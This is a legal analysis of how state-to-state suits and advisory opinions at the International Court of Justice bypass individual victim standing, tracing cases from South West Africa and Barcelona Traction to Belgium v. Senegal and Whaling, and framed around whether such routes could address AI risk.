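# State lawsuits and advisory opinions as substitutes for individual victim standing, and whether they could reach AI risk

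## Why courts ask for a victim, and who can go to court without one

International law has separate rules on what states must do and on who may complain when a state fails to do it. Human rights courts and committees will generally hear a person only if the alleged breach directly affects them. This requirement, called victim status, excludes most complaints about future dangers that threaten everyone alike. Two procedures at the International Court of Justice in The Hague (the Court, or ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, do not require victim status. One state may sue another for breaching a duty that each state owes to all the others, even if the breach did not harm the suing state. Certain UN bodies may also ask the Court for an advisory opinion, which is a non-binding answer to a legal question. Whether either procedure could be used against catastrophic risks from artificial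 intelligence depends on rules that judges developed in earlier cases about colonial rule, torture, genocide, nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases.

The French nuclear tests of 1995 illustrate the difference. On 13 June that year, President Jacques Chirac announced a last series of underground explosions on two atolls in French Polynesia. Vaihere Bordes and John Temeharo, who lived in Tahiti, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which hears individual cases under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. They argued, among other things, that the explosions would crack the atolls further and make a catastrophic accident more likely. In *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), the Committee noted that scientists disagreed sharply about the accident claim, held that it could not itself establish whether the claim was correct, and found that the two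 residents were not victims. It also repeated its earlier view that nuclear weapons are "among the greatest threats to the right to life".

New Zealand, several thousand kilometres from the atolls, objected to the same announcement. In its *Request for an Examination of the Situation*, the government asked the Court to resume a case it had brought against France in 1973. New Zealand did not have to name anyone the tests would make ill. The Court dismissed the request that September, but only because its earlier judgment had concerned tests in the atmosphere and France was now testing underground.

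New Zealand had its own people and waters to protect, so it was hardly a disinterested plaintiff. The law has since gone further. In its climate opinion of 23 July 2025 (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025), the Court said that any state may invoke another's responsibility for breaching the customary duties that protect the climate system, so even a distant, landlocked country could do so.

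### What a victim has to show

Article 34 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets individuals, non-governmental organisations and groups apply to the European Court of Human Rights (the Strasbourg Court) if they claim to be victims of a violation. The Court explained who counts as a victim in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), a case that an association of older Swiss women and several individual women brought over their government's climate policy. A direct victim is someone whom the state's act or omission has personally affected. An indirect victim is typically a close relative of a direct victim. People who fear a future violation can qualify only in highly exceptional circumstances, and they need reasonable and convincing evidence that a violation will probably affect them personally.

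The European Commission of Human Rights, which then filtered cases for the Strasbourg Court, already applied this standard in 1995, when nineteen French Polynesians challenged that year's nuclear tests. It rejected their application because "mere suspicion or conjecture" was not enough, European Voice (1995) reported. Some of the nineteen lived more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site and feared contamination through migrating fish. In a remark that bears on any hazardous technology, the Commission added that pointing to the dangers inherent in nuclear energy did not make someone a victim, since a great many human activities create risks. An applicant would have to argue in detail that the authorities had taken such poor precautions that an accident was probable enough to count as a violation.

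The victim requirement rests on the refusal to allow an *actio popularis*, a suit that someone with no personal stake brings in the public interest. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights gave several reasons for keeping that rule. Its role is reactive, and it normally examines how a law or policy affected the applicant rather than reviewing policy in the abstract. Climate change affects everyone to some degree, so a broad definition of "victim" would exclude nobody. And if anybody could sue, people would use the courts to change general policy, which would weaken the separation of powers to some extent. The Court also acknowledged that if it defined "victim" too narrowly, even obvious government failures might never reach it, and that the people who stand to suffer most from climate change already have little say in current decisions.

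The judges set a two-part test for individuals in climate cases. The applicant must face a high intensity of exposure to the adverse effects, and there must be a pressing need for individual protection because reasonable measures to reduce the harm are absent or inadequate. The judges called the threshold "especially high", and the individual women did not reach it. They let the association proceed, and it won. *Climate change litigation and the boundaries of victim Status in ECHR law* (2026) criticises that outcome as paradoxical given earlier Strasbourg cases, and as a disproportionate burden on individuals, who will not always have a suitable association to act for them.

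The criticism is fair, but for rare and very large disasters the harder problem is probably evidence. When judges apply a victim test before the event, they require proof that may exist only afterwards. The lawyer for the Tahitian residents conceded that cancers could take ten to thirty years to appear. Three decades later, a post on Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal blog, described a report that found systemic underestimation of the health risks from nuclear fallout in Polynesia and a lack of transparency about them. The report suggests how much applicants like Bordes and Temeharo may be unable to know, though it does not prove that they were right about the 1995 explosions, which took place underground.

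### Suits between states, and why three questions need separate answers

An individual whose case fails in Strasbourg cannot take it to the International Court of Justice. Under Article 34 of that court's Statute, "Only states may be parties in cases before the Court." The court's *The Court at a glance* explains that a state may take up the case of one of its nationals, which then becomes a dispute between states. But this still requires a national whom another state has wronged, so the victim problem remains for a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

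A dispute between states that ends in a binding judgment is a contentious case. The Court can decide one only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction, which is its power to hear the matter. They may give that consent in any of these ways:

- By **special agreement**, two states jointly hand over a dispute that already exists. This is of little use against a government that does not want to be in court.
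- By **compromissory clause**, the parties to a treaty accept in advance that one of them may take a dispute about that treaty to the Court. More than 300 treaties contain such a clause. It covers the interpretation and application of the treaty in question and nothing else.
- By **optional clause**, a state declares under Article 36(2) of the Statute that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes generally, towards any other state that has accepted the same obligation. Many governments attach reservations that exclude whole categories of dispute or set a time limit.

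A state's consent can also end. The UN Treaty Collection's register of optional clause declarations lists Brazil, Colombia and Bolivia among the states whose declarations have ended or expired. Switzerland, the Netherlands, Uruguay, the United Kingdom and others want more states to accept the Court's jurisdiction, and argue in a handbook on the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs website that the Court could then do far more to settle disputes peacefully.

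Arguments about suing over global dangers often go wrong at this point, because they run together matters that the Court decides one at a time:

- **Duty.** Does international law oblige the respondent state to do, or refrain from doing, the thing in question?
- **Standing.** Is this particular state entitled to complain of the breach?
- **Jurisdiction.** Has the respondent consented to the Court's hearing this claim?

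Suppose a government makes no serious attempt to regulate its industries' greenhouse gas emissions, and a country that has so far suffered no damage objects. After the 2025 opinion, there is a good case that the government has breached a duty, and the objecting country plainly has standing. But if the government has never accepted the Court's jurisdiction, the judges cannot rule on the claim, however grave the breach. The objecting country can still protest, negotiate and publicly demand that the conduct stop.

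The Court treated standing and jurisdiction as separate questions in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*. The Gambia, a West African state that shares no border with Myanmar, accused it of genocide against the Rohingya. In its judgment on Myanmar's preliminary objections, the International Court of Justice (2022) held that The Gambia had standing to invoke Myanmar's responsibility under several articles of the Genocide Convention. The Court's jurisdiction came from Article IX, the Convention's compromissory clause, which lets states bring disputes under the treaty to the Court. Without Article IX, The Gambia would have had the same legal interest, but the Court could not have heard the case.

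### Duties to everyone, and what an unharmed state may demand

States owe most of their obligations in international law to particular other states. If one country breaks a fishing agreement with its neighbour, that is a matter for the neighbour. An obligation *erga omnes* ("towards all") is one that each state owes to the international community as a whole. The Court first recognised such obligations in *Barcelona Traction* (1970), four years after it rejected a public-interest suit in *South West Africa*. An obligation *erga omnes partes* is the treaty equivalent, which each party owes to all the others because they share an interest in its performance.

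In its climate opinion, the Court classed the customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm to the climate system as *erga omnes*, so every state has a legal interest in it. It classed states' obligations under the UN climate convention and the Paris Agreement as *erga omnes partes*, so only parties to those treaties may invoke them. A state that withdraws from the Paris Agreement therefore loses its right to complain as a party, but it can still rely on the customary duty.

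The International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) is the fullest written account of who may invoke a state's responsibility. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts, and its Articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001, commended them to governments, and left open whether they would later be adopted in a firmer form. The Court nevertheless treats much of their content as existing law, and it quoted Article 48 as such in 2025.

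Under Article 42, a state counts as injured if the obligation was owed to it individually, as in the fishing example. It also counts as injured if the obligation was owed to a group of states or to the whole international community and the breach "specially affects" it. An island state that loses its coast to a rising sea is the obvious candidate. Finally, a breach injures every other state if it radically changes their position as regards further performance of the obligation. The usual example is disarmament, where one party's secret rearmament removes the others' reason for holding back.

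Article 48 lets a state that is not injured invoke another state's responsibility if the obligation is owed to a group that includes the uninjured state and protects a collective interest of that group, or if the obligation is owed to the international community as a whole. The uninjured state may demand that the wrongdoer stop a continuing breach and give assurances and guarantees that it will not happen again. It may also demand reparation, but only for the injured state or the beneficiaries of the obligation, who in a genocide case would be the people the Convention protects.

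For a danger that has not yet materialised, the remedy that matters is cessation. Under the 2025 opinion, a state can be responsible for a wrongful act whether or not the act has caused harm. A claimant has to prove damage, and a causal link between the act and the damage, only when seeking reparation. This is a large advantage over the Strasbourg test. But a claimant cannot ask a state to cease a wrong that it might commit in ten years, so it must identify a duty that the respondent is already breaching.

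The most likely source of one is due diligence, a duty to make adequate efforts to prevent harm. A state can breach it by doing too little while the harm is still a risk. The duty also extends to harm from private companies, because a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate companies under its jurisdiction, whether or not their conduct can be attributed to it.

### Asking the Court for an opinion

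The advisory procedure requires neither standing nor consent to be sued, because there is no claimant and no respondent. Under Article 96 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly and the Security Council may each ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on "any legal question". The General Assembly may authorise other bodies to ask, but only about legal questions that arise within the scope of their activities. In the 1990s, the Court declined to answer the World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons for this reason. The Court's *The General Assembly of the United Nations requests an advisory opinion* (2024) reports that two other UN organs, one subsidiary organ of the Assembly, one related organisation and fifteen specialised agencies have that permission. States and individuals cannot request an opinion on their own.

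A government that wants an opinion therefore has to win votes rather than show an injury. The climate request had 132 states as co-sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. The Court's registry then notifies the states entitled to appear, and the Court invites written and then oral statements from them and from organisations likely to have useful information. Private people can take part only if a participating state or organisation brings them. At the climate hearings, the director of Pacific Island Students Fighting Climate Change appeared in the delegation of the Pacific Community, an intergovernmental organisation, and the Netherlands brought a youth representative.

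The question must be a legal one, a requirement that is easier to meet than it sounds. In 2025 the Court took one paragraph to find that questions about states' obligations, and the consequences of breaching them, were legal questions. The Court can also answer a vaguely drafted question, because it can interpret what is being asked, but its answer depends heavily on the wording. In the 2025 case the Assembly had asked about climate obligations in general, so the Court did not decide whether any particular state had broken them.

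Article 65 of the Statute provides that the Court "may" give an opinion, which the judges read as leaving them free to refuse. But they regard answering as their contribution to the work of the United Nations, and hold that only "compelling reasons" justify a refusal. One participant in the climate proceedings argued that there was such a reason, because by answering the judges would be making law rather than applying it. The Court dealt with the whole question of discretion in six paragraphs. It answered this objection with a passage from its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which it had explained that it states the existing law and does not legislate, even where it has to specify the law's scope or note its general trend.

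## South West Africa and Barcelona Traction: the Court refuses public-interest suits, then leaves room for them

South West Africa, now Namibia, was a German colony until the First World War. The victors placed Germany's colonies under mandates instead of annexing them. Under each mandate, one country administered a territory on behalf of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN. South Africa received the mandate for South West Africa in December 1920. It could govern the territory as part of its own, but it had to do its utmost for the well-being and progress of the inhabitants, a duty that the League's founding treaty called a "sacred trust of civilization". It also had to report every year to the League's Council.

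After the League dissolved in 1946, South Africa kept the territory, practised apartheid there, and argued that its duties under the mandate had lapsed. On 4 November 1960, Ethiopia and Liberia, both former members of the League, brought identical cases against it. They asked the Court to declare that the mandate was still in force, that apartheid violated it, and that South Africa had to stop, but they did not ask for compensation.

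### Two years to win, four more to lose

The mandate's compromissory clause let South Africa and other League members take "any dispute whatever" about its provisions to the Permanent Court of International Justice, whose role the present Court took over. In December 1962 the Court rejected South Africa's four objections to jurisdiction by eight votes to seven. South Africa then filed a ten-volume defence, and in 1965 the Court held 99 public hearings and heard fourteen witnesses.

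On 18 July 1966 the Court dismissed the South West Africa case without deciding whether apartheid breached the mandate. The judges split seven to seven, and the President, Sir Percy Spender, who had dissented in 1962, used his casting vote to reject the claims.

In *South West Africa (Liberia v. South Africa)* (1966), the International Court of Justice based its reasoning on a division between two kinds of provision in South Africa's mandate. Some gave League members benefits of their own, the only notable one here being their missionaries' freedom to enter the territory and work there. The rest concerned South Africa's conduct towards the inhabitants. If South Africa had expelled a Liberian missionary, Liberia might have had a claim. But South Africa owed its duties under the conduct provisions to the League as an institution and answered for them to its Council. Other members could complain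 in the League's Assembly or Council, but they had no separate right to call South Africa to account. They did not gain that right when the League dissolved, because they had never had it as members.

Ethiopia and Liberia replied that the 1962 judgment had settled this, because if they could invoke the compromissory clause, they must have a sufficient interest in the claim. The Court disagreed, holding that such a clause lets a certain class of state bring a certain class of dispute, but that the right the claimant asserts must come from another source. It treated that right as part of the merits, so a judgment on jurisdiction could not have settled it. The distinction is sound, and the Court relied on a similar one in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, but that does not mean the majority applied it correctly to the mandate.

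The claimants' last argument was that individual members had to be able to sue, because otherwise South Africa could ignore the mandate as it pleased. The Council normally acted by unanimity, South Africa could vote there on its own mandate, and any advisory opinion the Council requested would not bind South Africa. The judges largely accepted this description but rejected the conclusion. They said the League's founders had deliberately set up a system that worked by discussion and negotiation, and that obligations nobody can enforce in court had "always been the rule rather than the exception" in international affairs. When the founders did want individual states to police a duty, they wrote that into the text. The treaties that protected minorities in Europe, which largely the same people drafted at about the same time, let members of the Council take a dispute to court.

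The judges added that the necessity argument amounted to a plea for an *actio popularis*. Some national legal systems had such a procedure, they said, but "it is not known to international law as it stands at present".

The judgment is narrower than the rule lawyers often take from that sentence, which is that a state must have suffered harm. The judges expressly declined to base their decision on the absence of any material interest. They held that a legal interest must be clearly vested in the claimant by "some text or instrument, or rule of law", and that humanitarian concern could not create one by itself. A treaty that gave every party the right to complain would meet that test, and so would a new rule of general law. The judges also worried that the Council would have lost its authority if forty or fifty states had each been entitled to tell South Africa how to run the territory, and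 that concern remains.

### The dissents, and what the UN did next

In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Jessup* (1966), the American judge Philip Jessup called the judgment "completely unfounded in law". He complained that the majority had rejected the claims on a ground missing from South Africa's final submissions, though the majority noted that South Africa had raised it in its written pleadings. On standing, he argued that the claimants sought only a declaration of what the mandate required, not damages. The Court had already found in 1962 that they could bring the action, and in his view they did not have to show any further interest to obtain a declaration.

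In support, Jessup quoted Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, one of the seven judges on the other side, who had written in 1963 that a state claiming no compensation could win by proving the breach alone. The quotation does not quite answer the majority. Fitzmaurice meant that such a claimant need not prove that the breach caused it damage, whereas the majority objected that South Africa had never owed Ethiopia and Liberia the duty.

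Sir Louis Mbanefo, the Nigerian judge whom the claimants had chosen to sit in the case, held in *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Louis Mbanefo* that a general interest in the proper performance of a multilateral treaty like the mandate was enough legal interest to bring a claim. Lawyers would now say that such a treaty creates obligations *erga omnes partes*.

The General Assembly declared the mandate at an end in October 1966, and in 1970 the Security Council asked the Court for an advisory opinion. The Court replied in 1971 that South Africa's presence in Namibia was illegal, that it had to withdraw, and that apartheid there violated the UN Charter. The Court had now answered most of the questions Ethiopia and Liberia had raised, without anyone having to show standing. South Africa did not leave until Namibia became independent in 1990.

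### A famous passage in a case about shareholders

The statement lawyers most often contrast with the 1966 judgment comes from a dispute over an electricity business. Barcelona Traction, Light and Power was a Canadian company that operated in Spain through subsidiaries. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and its property was later sold. Belgium sued Spain for compensation, saying that Belgians owned 88 per cent of the shares.

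The International Court of Justice (1970) rejected the claim by fifteen votes to one. Any wrong by Spain would have been to the company, and ordinarily only Canada could complain on the company's behalf. The judges feared that if every shareholder's government could sue as well, competing claims would create confusion and insecurity in international business.

Before reaching that result, the Court distinguished the duties a state owes to a foreign investor's home country from those it owes to the international community as a whole. Because the second group protects such important rights, "all States can be held to have a legal interest in their protection". These duties are called obligations *erga omnes*. The Court's examples included the bans on aggression and genocide, and the rules on the basic rights of the human person, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination.

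Ethiopia and Liberia had complained about racial discrimination, and the Court had found that they lacked a "legal interest". The passage does not mention the 1966 judgment, but it is hard to read without thinking of that case. Strictly, the two are consistent, because in 1966 the Court required a rule that vests the interest in the claimant, and in 1970 it described such a rule.

Still, the passage was an *obiter dictum*, a remark made in passing that did not affect the outcome. Belgium wanted money for Belgian shareholders and was not relying on a duty owed to everyone. The Court described obligations *erga omnes* only to contrast them with duties towards foreign investors, where a state complaining of a breach must first establish its own right. Because the case did not depend on the remark, the Court never had to say whether a state with a legal interest in an obligation *erga omnes*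 could sue on that basis or only protest.

Later, in paragraph 91, the judges seemed to take back part of what they had said. They noted that human rights include protection against denial of justice, the kind of wrong Belgium alleged. But worldwide human rights treaties, they said, "do not confer on States the capacity to protect the victims" whatever their nationality. Only regional arrangements gave States that capacity, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, under which any party may complain about another party's violations.

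One way to reconcile the paragraphs is to confine the first to the gravest wrongs. Every state would then have an interest in suppressing slavery, but whether it could enforce ordinary guarantees, such as a fair hearing, would depend on the relevant treaty. Another is to read paragraph 91 as describing only the treaties that existed in 1970. The Court did not choose between these readings, so if a government tried to enforce a worldwide human rights treaty on behalf of foreigners, both it and the respondent could cite the judgment in support.

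### East Timor and the absent state

In the next case, Portugal lost even though it relied on a duty owed *erga omnes*. Portugal had ruled East Timor since the sixteenth century. Indonesian forces invaded in December 1975 and occupied the territory, and the UN General Assembly rejected the claim that it had become part of Indonesia. Australia recognised the annexation in stages, and in 1989 it signed a treaty with Indonesia to jointly exploit the seabed resources in the "Timor Gap" between the two coasts. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning East Timor (Portugal v. Australia)* (1995), Portugal, which still considered itself the administering power, alleged that by making this treaty Australia had infringed the East Timorese people's right to self-determination and Portugal's own powers.

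Portugal and Australia had both accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice under the optional clause, but Indonesia had not. The Court agreed with Portugal that the right to self-determination is *erga omnes*. However, it upheld what it regarded as Australia's principal objection, that the Court could not decide the claim without ruling on Indonesia's rights and obligations.

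It came from the International Court of Justice's *Case of the Monetary Gold Removed from Rome in 1943* (1954). German forces had taken the gold from Rome, and an arbitrator later found that it belonged to Albania. France, the United Kingdom and the United States were responsible for distributing it. Britain wanted the gold as part payment of damages that Albania owed it for mines that had struck British warships. Italy wanted it as compensation for Albania's seizure of a bank in which the Italian state was a major shareholder. Italy sued the three governments, which had all consented to the Court's jurisdiction. But Italy could be entitled to the gold only if Albania had wronged it, and Albania had not consented to the Court deciding that question. The Court declined to rule because Albania's legal interests would be the very subject matter of the decision.

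The test is whether the Court would have to judge the absent state's conduct before it could judge the respondent's. If a judgment would only have implications for the absent state, the case can go ahead. In 1992, the Court let Nauru proceed against Australia alone over phosphate mining on the island, which Australia had administered jointly with Britain and New Zealand. A finding against Australia might well suggest that the other two were also responsible, but the Court did not have to decide that first.

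Portugal made two arguments to avoid the rule. It first said that it was complaining only about Australia's own behaviour in negotiating with the wrong government. The judges answered that they could not call Indonesia the wrong government without deciding whether it had lawfully entered and remained in East Timor. Portugal then said that UN resolutions had already settled the matter, so the Court could rely on them. The judges disagreed, because although some resolutions described Portugal as the administering power, this did not by itself oblige other states to deal only with Portugal over the seabed.

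The claim failed by fourteen votes to two. *Dissenting opinion of Judge Weeramantry* fully supports what the Court said about self-determination but disagrees that Indonesia's absence prevented a decision.

The rule follows from the principle of consent, and it would be odd if Portugal could have obtained a ruling on Indonesia's invasion by suing Australia. But it has the ugly consequence that a respondent is safer the more completely its wrong depends on another state's. A government accused of arming another that commits atrocities could raise the same objection if the Court would first have to find that the atrocities took place and the alleged perpetrator had not accepted its jurisdiction.

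### Grave wrongs and missing consent

Portugal was able to bring Australia before the Court, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo had trouble doing the same with Rwanda. In 2002 it sued Rwanda over atrocities that it said Rwandan troops had committed on its territory, invoking the Genocide Convention among other treaties. Rwanda had joined the Convention with a reservation excluding Article IX, the compromissory clause. Congo argued that the reservation was invalid because the prohibition of genocide is a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot contract out of it.

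In its judgment of 3 February 2006, the Court agreed that the prohibition has that status but held, by fifteen votes to two, that it had no jurisdiction. A state must consent to the Court's jurisdiction even when a norm is peremptory or an obligation is owed *erga omnes*. Rwanda was still bound not to commit genocide, but its reservation prevented other states from suing it at the Court under the Convention. Five judges in the majority wrote separately that it was a very grave matter that a state could shield itself in this way.

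### What was still open before 2012

A few months before the Rwanda judgment, the Institute of International Law, a private association of international lawyers, offered an answer to the question the Court had left open in 1970. Its resolution *Obligations Erga Omnes in International Law* (2005), adopted in Kraków, covers obligations *erga omnes* and *erga omnes partes*, and gives uninjured states much the same remedies as Article 48 of the International Law Commission's text.

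Under Article 3 of the resolution, a state to which the alleged wrongdoer owes the duty has standing to sue if there is a jurisdictional link between the two. The Court had not gone that far. The lawyers also proposed that other states owed the duty should be able to take part in the proceedings under special rules, which partly answers the 1966 worry about dozens of uncoordinated guardians. Their list of examples of such duties was longer than the Court's in 1970 and included self-determination and the environment of common spaces.

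The resolution was not binding, and the Court did not uphold a claim on this basis until Belgium's case against Senegal in 2012. Before that case, it had not withdrawn its remark about the *actio popularis*. It also had not said whether a party to a worldwide human rights treaty could sue when none of the victims were its nationals, or whether an unharmed state could sue when a harmed state preferred not to.

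## Belgium v. Senegal (2012): standing without injury under the Torture Convention

Hissène Habré led a rebellion that took power in Chad in June 1982, and he ruled until his former security adviser, Idriss Déby, overthrew him in December 1990. His government allegedly jailed, tortured and killed opponents on a large scale. Senegal granted Habré asylum, and he settled in Dakar. The long effort to try him there led to the first case in which the Court upheld a state's claim without asking whether the state had suffered any injury.

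### Nine years without a trial

According to the International Court of Justice's *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012), seven Chadians and a victims' association filed a criminal complaint in Dakar in January 2000. An investigating judge indicted Habré and put him under house arrest. That July, an appeal court annulled the proceedings because Senegalese law did not let the country's courts try a foreigner for crimes committed against foreigners abroad.

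Other victims went to Belgium, whose courts could then try such crimes wherever they had happened. After a long investigation, a Belgian judge issued an arrest warrant in September 2005, and Belgium asked Senegal to extradite Habré. The Dakar appeal court refused, holding that a former head of state keeps his immunity. The next day Senegal referred the matter to the African Union, which in July 2006 told Senegal to try Habré "on behalf of Africa".

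Belgium and Senegal were both parties to the 1984 UN Convention against Torture. Under Article 5, a state must give its courts the power to try a suspected torturer present in its territory. Under Article 6, it must immediately make a preliminary inquiry into the facts, and under Article 7, it must submit the case to its prosecuting authorities if it does not extradite the suspect.

The Chadian victims had their own remedy, and several of them complained to the Committee against Torture, the expert body that monitors the Convention. In May 2006 the Committee found that Senegal had breached Articles 5 and 7, but its findings do not bind a state the way a judgment of the Court does. Senegal amended its criminal law in 2007 and its constitution in 2008, then said it could not afford the trial. When Belgium applied to the Court on 19 February 2009, nine years after the first complaint, Senegal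 had still not opened an inquiry.

### Why the customary-law claim failed

Belgium relied on Article 30, the Convention's compromissory clause, and on both states' optional clause declarations. Article 30 requires that negotiation has failed to settle the dispute, that one side has asked for arbitration, and that six months have passed without agreement on how to organise it. Senegal had never answered Belgium's request for arbitration, and the judges held that its silence met the last condition.

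The Court was stricter about whether a dispute existed. One state must have made a claim that the other positively opposed, in principle before the application was filed. The claim under Article 5 failed this test because Senegal had changed its law in 2007. Belgium's more ambitious claim, that customary international law required Senegal to prosecute Habré for crimes against humanity, war crimes and genocide, also failed. Belgium's diplomatic notes had asserted duties only under the Convention, so Senegal had had no reason to take a position on custom. The Court found by fourteen votes to two that it had no jurisdiction over this part of the case.

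One of the two was Serge Sur, whom Senegal had appointed for the case because the Court had no Senegalese judge. His *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Sur* (2012) objected that the optional clause declarations gave the Court jurisdiction over the customary claim. He suspected that his colleagues wanted to avoid having to say that no such customary duty existed.

The judgment covers only duties under a treaty and did not settle whether an unharmed state can sue over a customary obligation *erga omnes*. A practical lesson for future claimants is to put every legal ground to the other government in writing before filing.

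### From a common interest to a right to sue

Senegal objected to Belgium's standing because none of Habré's alleged victims had been Belgian at the time of the crimes. Belgium admitted this but argued that, as a party to the Convention, it could demand that any other party comply with it. Belgium also claimed a special interest because its own courts were investigating Habré and it had asked for his extradition.

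The judges began with the Convention's preamble, which gives its purpose as making the struggle against torture more effective throughout the world. From this they inferred that the parties share an interest in preventing torture and in seeing that torturers do not go unpunished. A state's duties to investigate and prosecute arise whenever a suspect is present in its territory, whatever the nationality of the suspect or the victims and wherever the alleged crimes took place. The judges concluded that all the other parties have a common interest in that state's compliance, so it owes these duties to all of them, as obligations *erga omnes partes*. They cited the passage in *Barcelona Traction* on the "legal interest" of all states, and a 1951 advisory opinion in which the Court had said that parties to the Genocide Convention have no interests of their own in it, only a common one.

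In a single paragraph, the Court then reasoned that this common interest "implies" an entitlement to bring a claim. If a claimant needed a special interest, in many cases no state could sue. The Court concluded that "any State party to the Convention may invoke the responsibility of another State party" to establish an alleged breach and bring it to an end. Ethiopia and Liberia had unsuccessfully made a similar practical argument in *South West Africa*.

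Since Belgium could sue as a party to the Convention, the judges said they did not need to decide whether it also had a special interest. That interest was open to doubt because the Belgian complainants had acquired their nationality well after the events. In 2003 Belgium had also narrowed its own law, so that in new cases a victim had to have been Belgian, or to have lived in Belgium for at least three years, when the crime took place. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Xue* (2012) described Belgium's link to the case as "apparently fragile".

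### What Senegal had to do

The Court found that Senegal had breached Article 6 by not starting an inquiry in 2000 at the latest, and Article 7 by not submitting the case for prosecution. It held that a shortage of money, the referral to the African Union and the rulings of Senegal's own courts did not justify the delay. It also held that Senegal's duties under the Convention were not affected by a 2010 ruling of the West African regional court, which allowed Senegal to try Habré only before a special international tribunal.

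The Court limited Senegal's duty to prosecute to acts after 26 June 1987, when the Convention entered into force for Senegal. The duty therefore did not cover the first five of Habré's eight years in power, although Senegal was free to try him for those as well. Belgium could complain about Senegal's conduct from July 1999, when Belgium itself became bound by the Convention.

The judges unanimously ordered Senegal to submit the case to its prosecuting authorities "without further delay" if it did not extradite Habré. They did not order extradition to Belgium, explaining that prosecution was an obligation and extradition was an option that could relieve Senegal of it. Belgium thus obtained an order to end a continuing breach. It had not asked for reparation, so the Court did not consider whether an unharmed state could also claim that.

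A month later, Senegal and the African Union agreed to create the Extraordinary African Chambers, a special tribunal within Senegal's courts. On 30 May 2016 the tribunal convicted Habré of crimes against humanity, war crimes and torture, and sentenced him to life imprisonment. An appeal chamber upheld the sentence in 2017, and Habré died in 2021.

It is hard to say how much of this Senegal would have done without the judgment. Donors had agreed on a budget of €8.6 million in 2010, the African Union had been calling for a special tribunal since January 2011, and Senegal had elected a new president a few months before the ruling. But Senegal had had the African Union's mandate for six years and the promise of money for nearly two without starting a trial.

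### Objections from three judges

Judges Xue and Sur voted against admitting Belgium's claims. Judge Skotnikov voted to admit them but rejected the Court's reasoning (*Separate opinion of Judge Skotnikov*, 2012). He thought Belgium could sue because it had opened criminal proceedings, requested extradition and negotiated with Senegal, and that the Court should have relied on those grounds alone.

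All three found little authority for the wider rule. Xue noted that *Barcelona Traction* had left open who may sue. The Court had since mentioned obligations *erga omnes* in several cases without holding that a common interest was enough to bring a claim. Sur wrote that the obligation had been produced "like a rabbit from a magician's hat". He added that the 1951 opinion had allowed states to attach reservations to the Genocide Convention, which makes it an odd source for a strict common regime.

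This is a largely accurate description of the judgment. The judges did not mention paragraph 91 of *Barcelona Traction*, which seems to support the opposite conclusion.

Article 48 of the International Law Commission's text, on claims by uninjured states, would have been better support. Sur anticipated this argument and objected that the Commission itself had regarded the article as developing the law, not stating existing custom. Skotnikov quoted the Commission's commentary, under which a state needs a specific right, such as a treaty right, to invoke responsibility "on its own account". But a state that sues under Article 48 is not acting on its own account, so the quotation is a weaker objection than he supposed. Sur's objection is harder to answer, and the Court was probably helping to create the rule it applied in 2012.

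Governments had not behaved as if they had such a right, either. Sur observed that the Convention had been in force for 25 years, and he knew of no party that had demanded a suspect's prosecution solely on the basis of being a party. Nobody had called on Chad to prosecute the many alleged perpetrators still living there. He also suggested that Belgium, which had retreated from universal jurisdiction under American pressure, was trying to revive it against a much easier opponent. Governments may leave a right unused because of cost or diplomacy, so their inaction does not prove that the right does not exist. But his remark about easy opponents is a fair warning, because if any party may sue, governments will choose their respondents and have little reason to choose powerful ones.

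Under Article 21 of the Convention, one party may complain to the Committee against Torture about another only if both have accepted the procedure. Under Article 30, a state may refuse the Court's jurisdiction when it joins. Xue argued from this text that if the drafters had meant to create duties owed to everyone, they would have made both procedures compulsory. She also thought that Article 21 and the Committee's other monitoring work already served the common interest, so it did not matter if no state could sue.

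But opting out of Article 30 affects jurisdiction, not standing. A state that opts out does not consent to the International Court of Justice deciding disputes under the Convention, though its duties remain the same, as Rwanda's did under the Genocide Convention. Senegal had ratified the Torture Convention without reservation.

Sur made a subtler version of this argument: the drafters would not have needed a special procedure for disinterested complaints if every party already had a general right to make them. That inference is reasonable but not compelling, since a state might well want a cheaper forum than The Hague. Sur's own account of who could sue also shows why the majority resisted his view. He would have limited the right to states that the Convention obliges to establish jurisdiction, because the torture happened in their territory or the suspect is their national. In Habré's case,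 only Chad would have met either test. If a ruler were still in power and one of his torturers had found shelter abroad, the only state able to complain would be the one that had employed the torturer.

Skotnikov accepted that human rights treaties contain duties owed to all the parties but denied that this gives each party a right to sue. Article 33 of the European Convention on Human Rights expressly allows any party to bring another before the Strasbourg Court. He argued that if every such treaty implied the same right, writing it down would make no difference.

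One answer is that Article 33 also gives the Strasbourg Court jurisdiction over such complaints, so it would have a purpose even if standing were implied. Another is that drafters often spell out what they want to put beyond doubt. Neither answer shows that the Torture Convention implies the right. To show that, the majority had to rely on its practical point that there might otherwise be nobody to complain. I think that is a good reason for the rule, though the Court gave it one sentence.

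### Whales and Syrian prisons

The objections did not prevail. Longobardo concludes in *The Standing of Indirectly Injured States in the Litigation of Community Interests* that, since 2012, the Court has not hesitated to recognise the standing of states that a breach affects only indirectly. The Court has extended the reasoning to genocide in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*.

In 2010 Australia sued Japan over a research programme that issued permits to kill whales in the Southern Ocean. The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling (1946) exempts scientific research from its limits on hunting, but Australia argued that the programme did not qualify. In answer to a judge's question, Australia said it was not claiming as an injured state but upholding an interest it shared with all the other parties to the convention. Japan contested jurisdiction but not standing. In *Whaling in the Antarctic*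 (2014), the Court ruled for Australia by twelve votes to four and ordered Japan to revoke the permits, without discussing standing.

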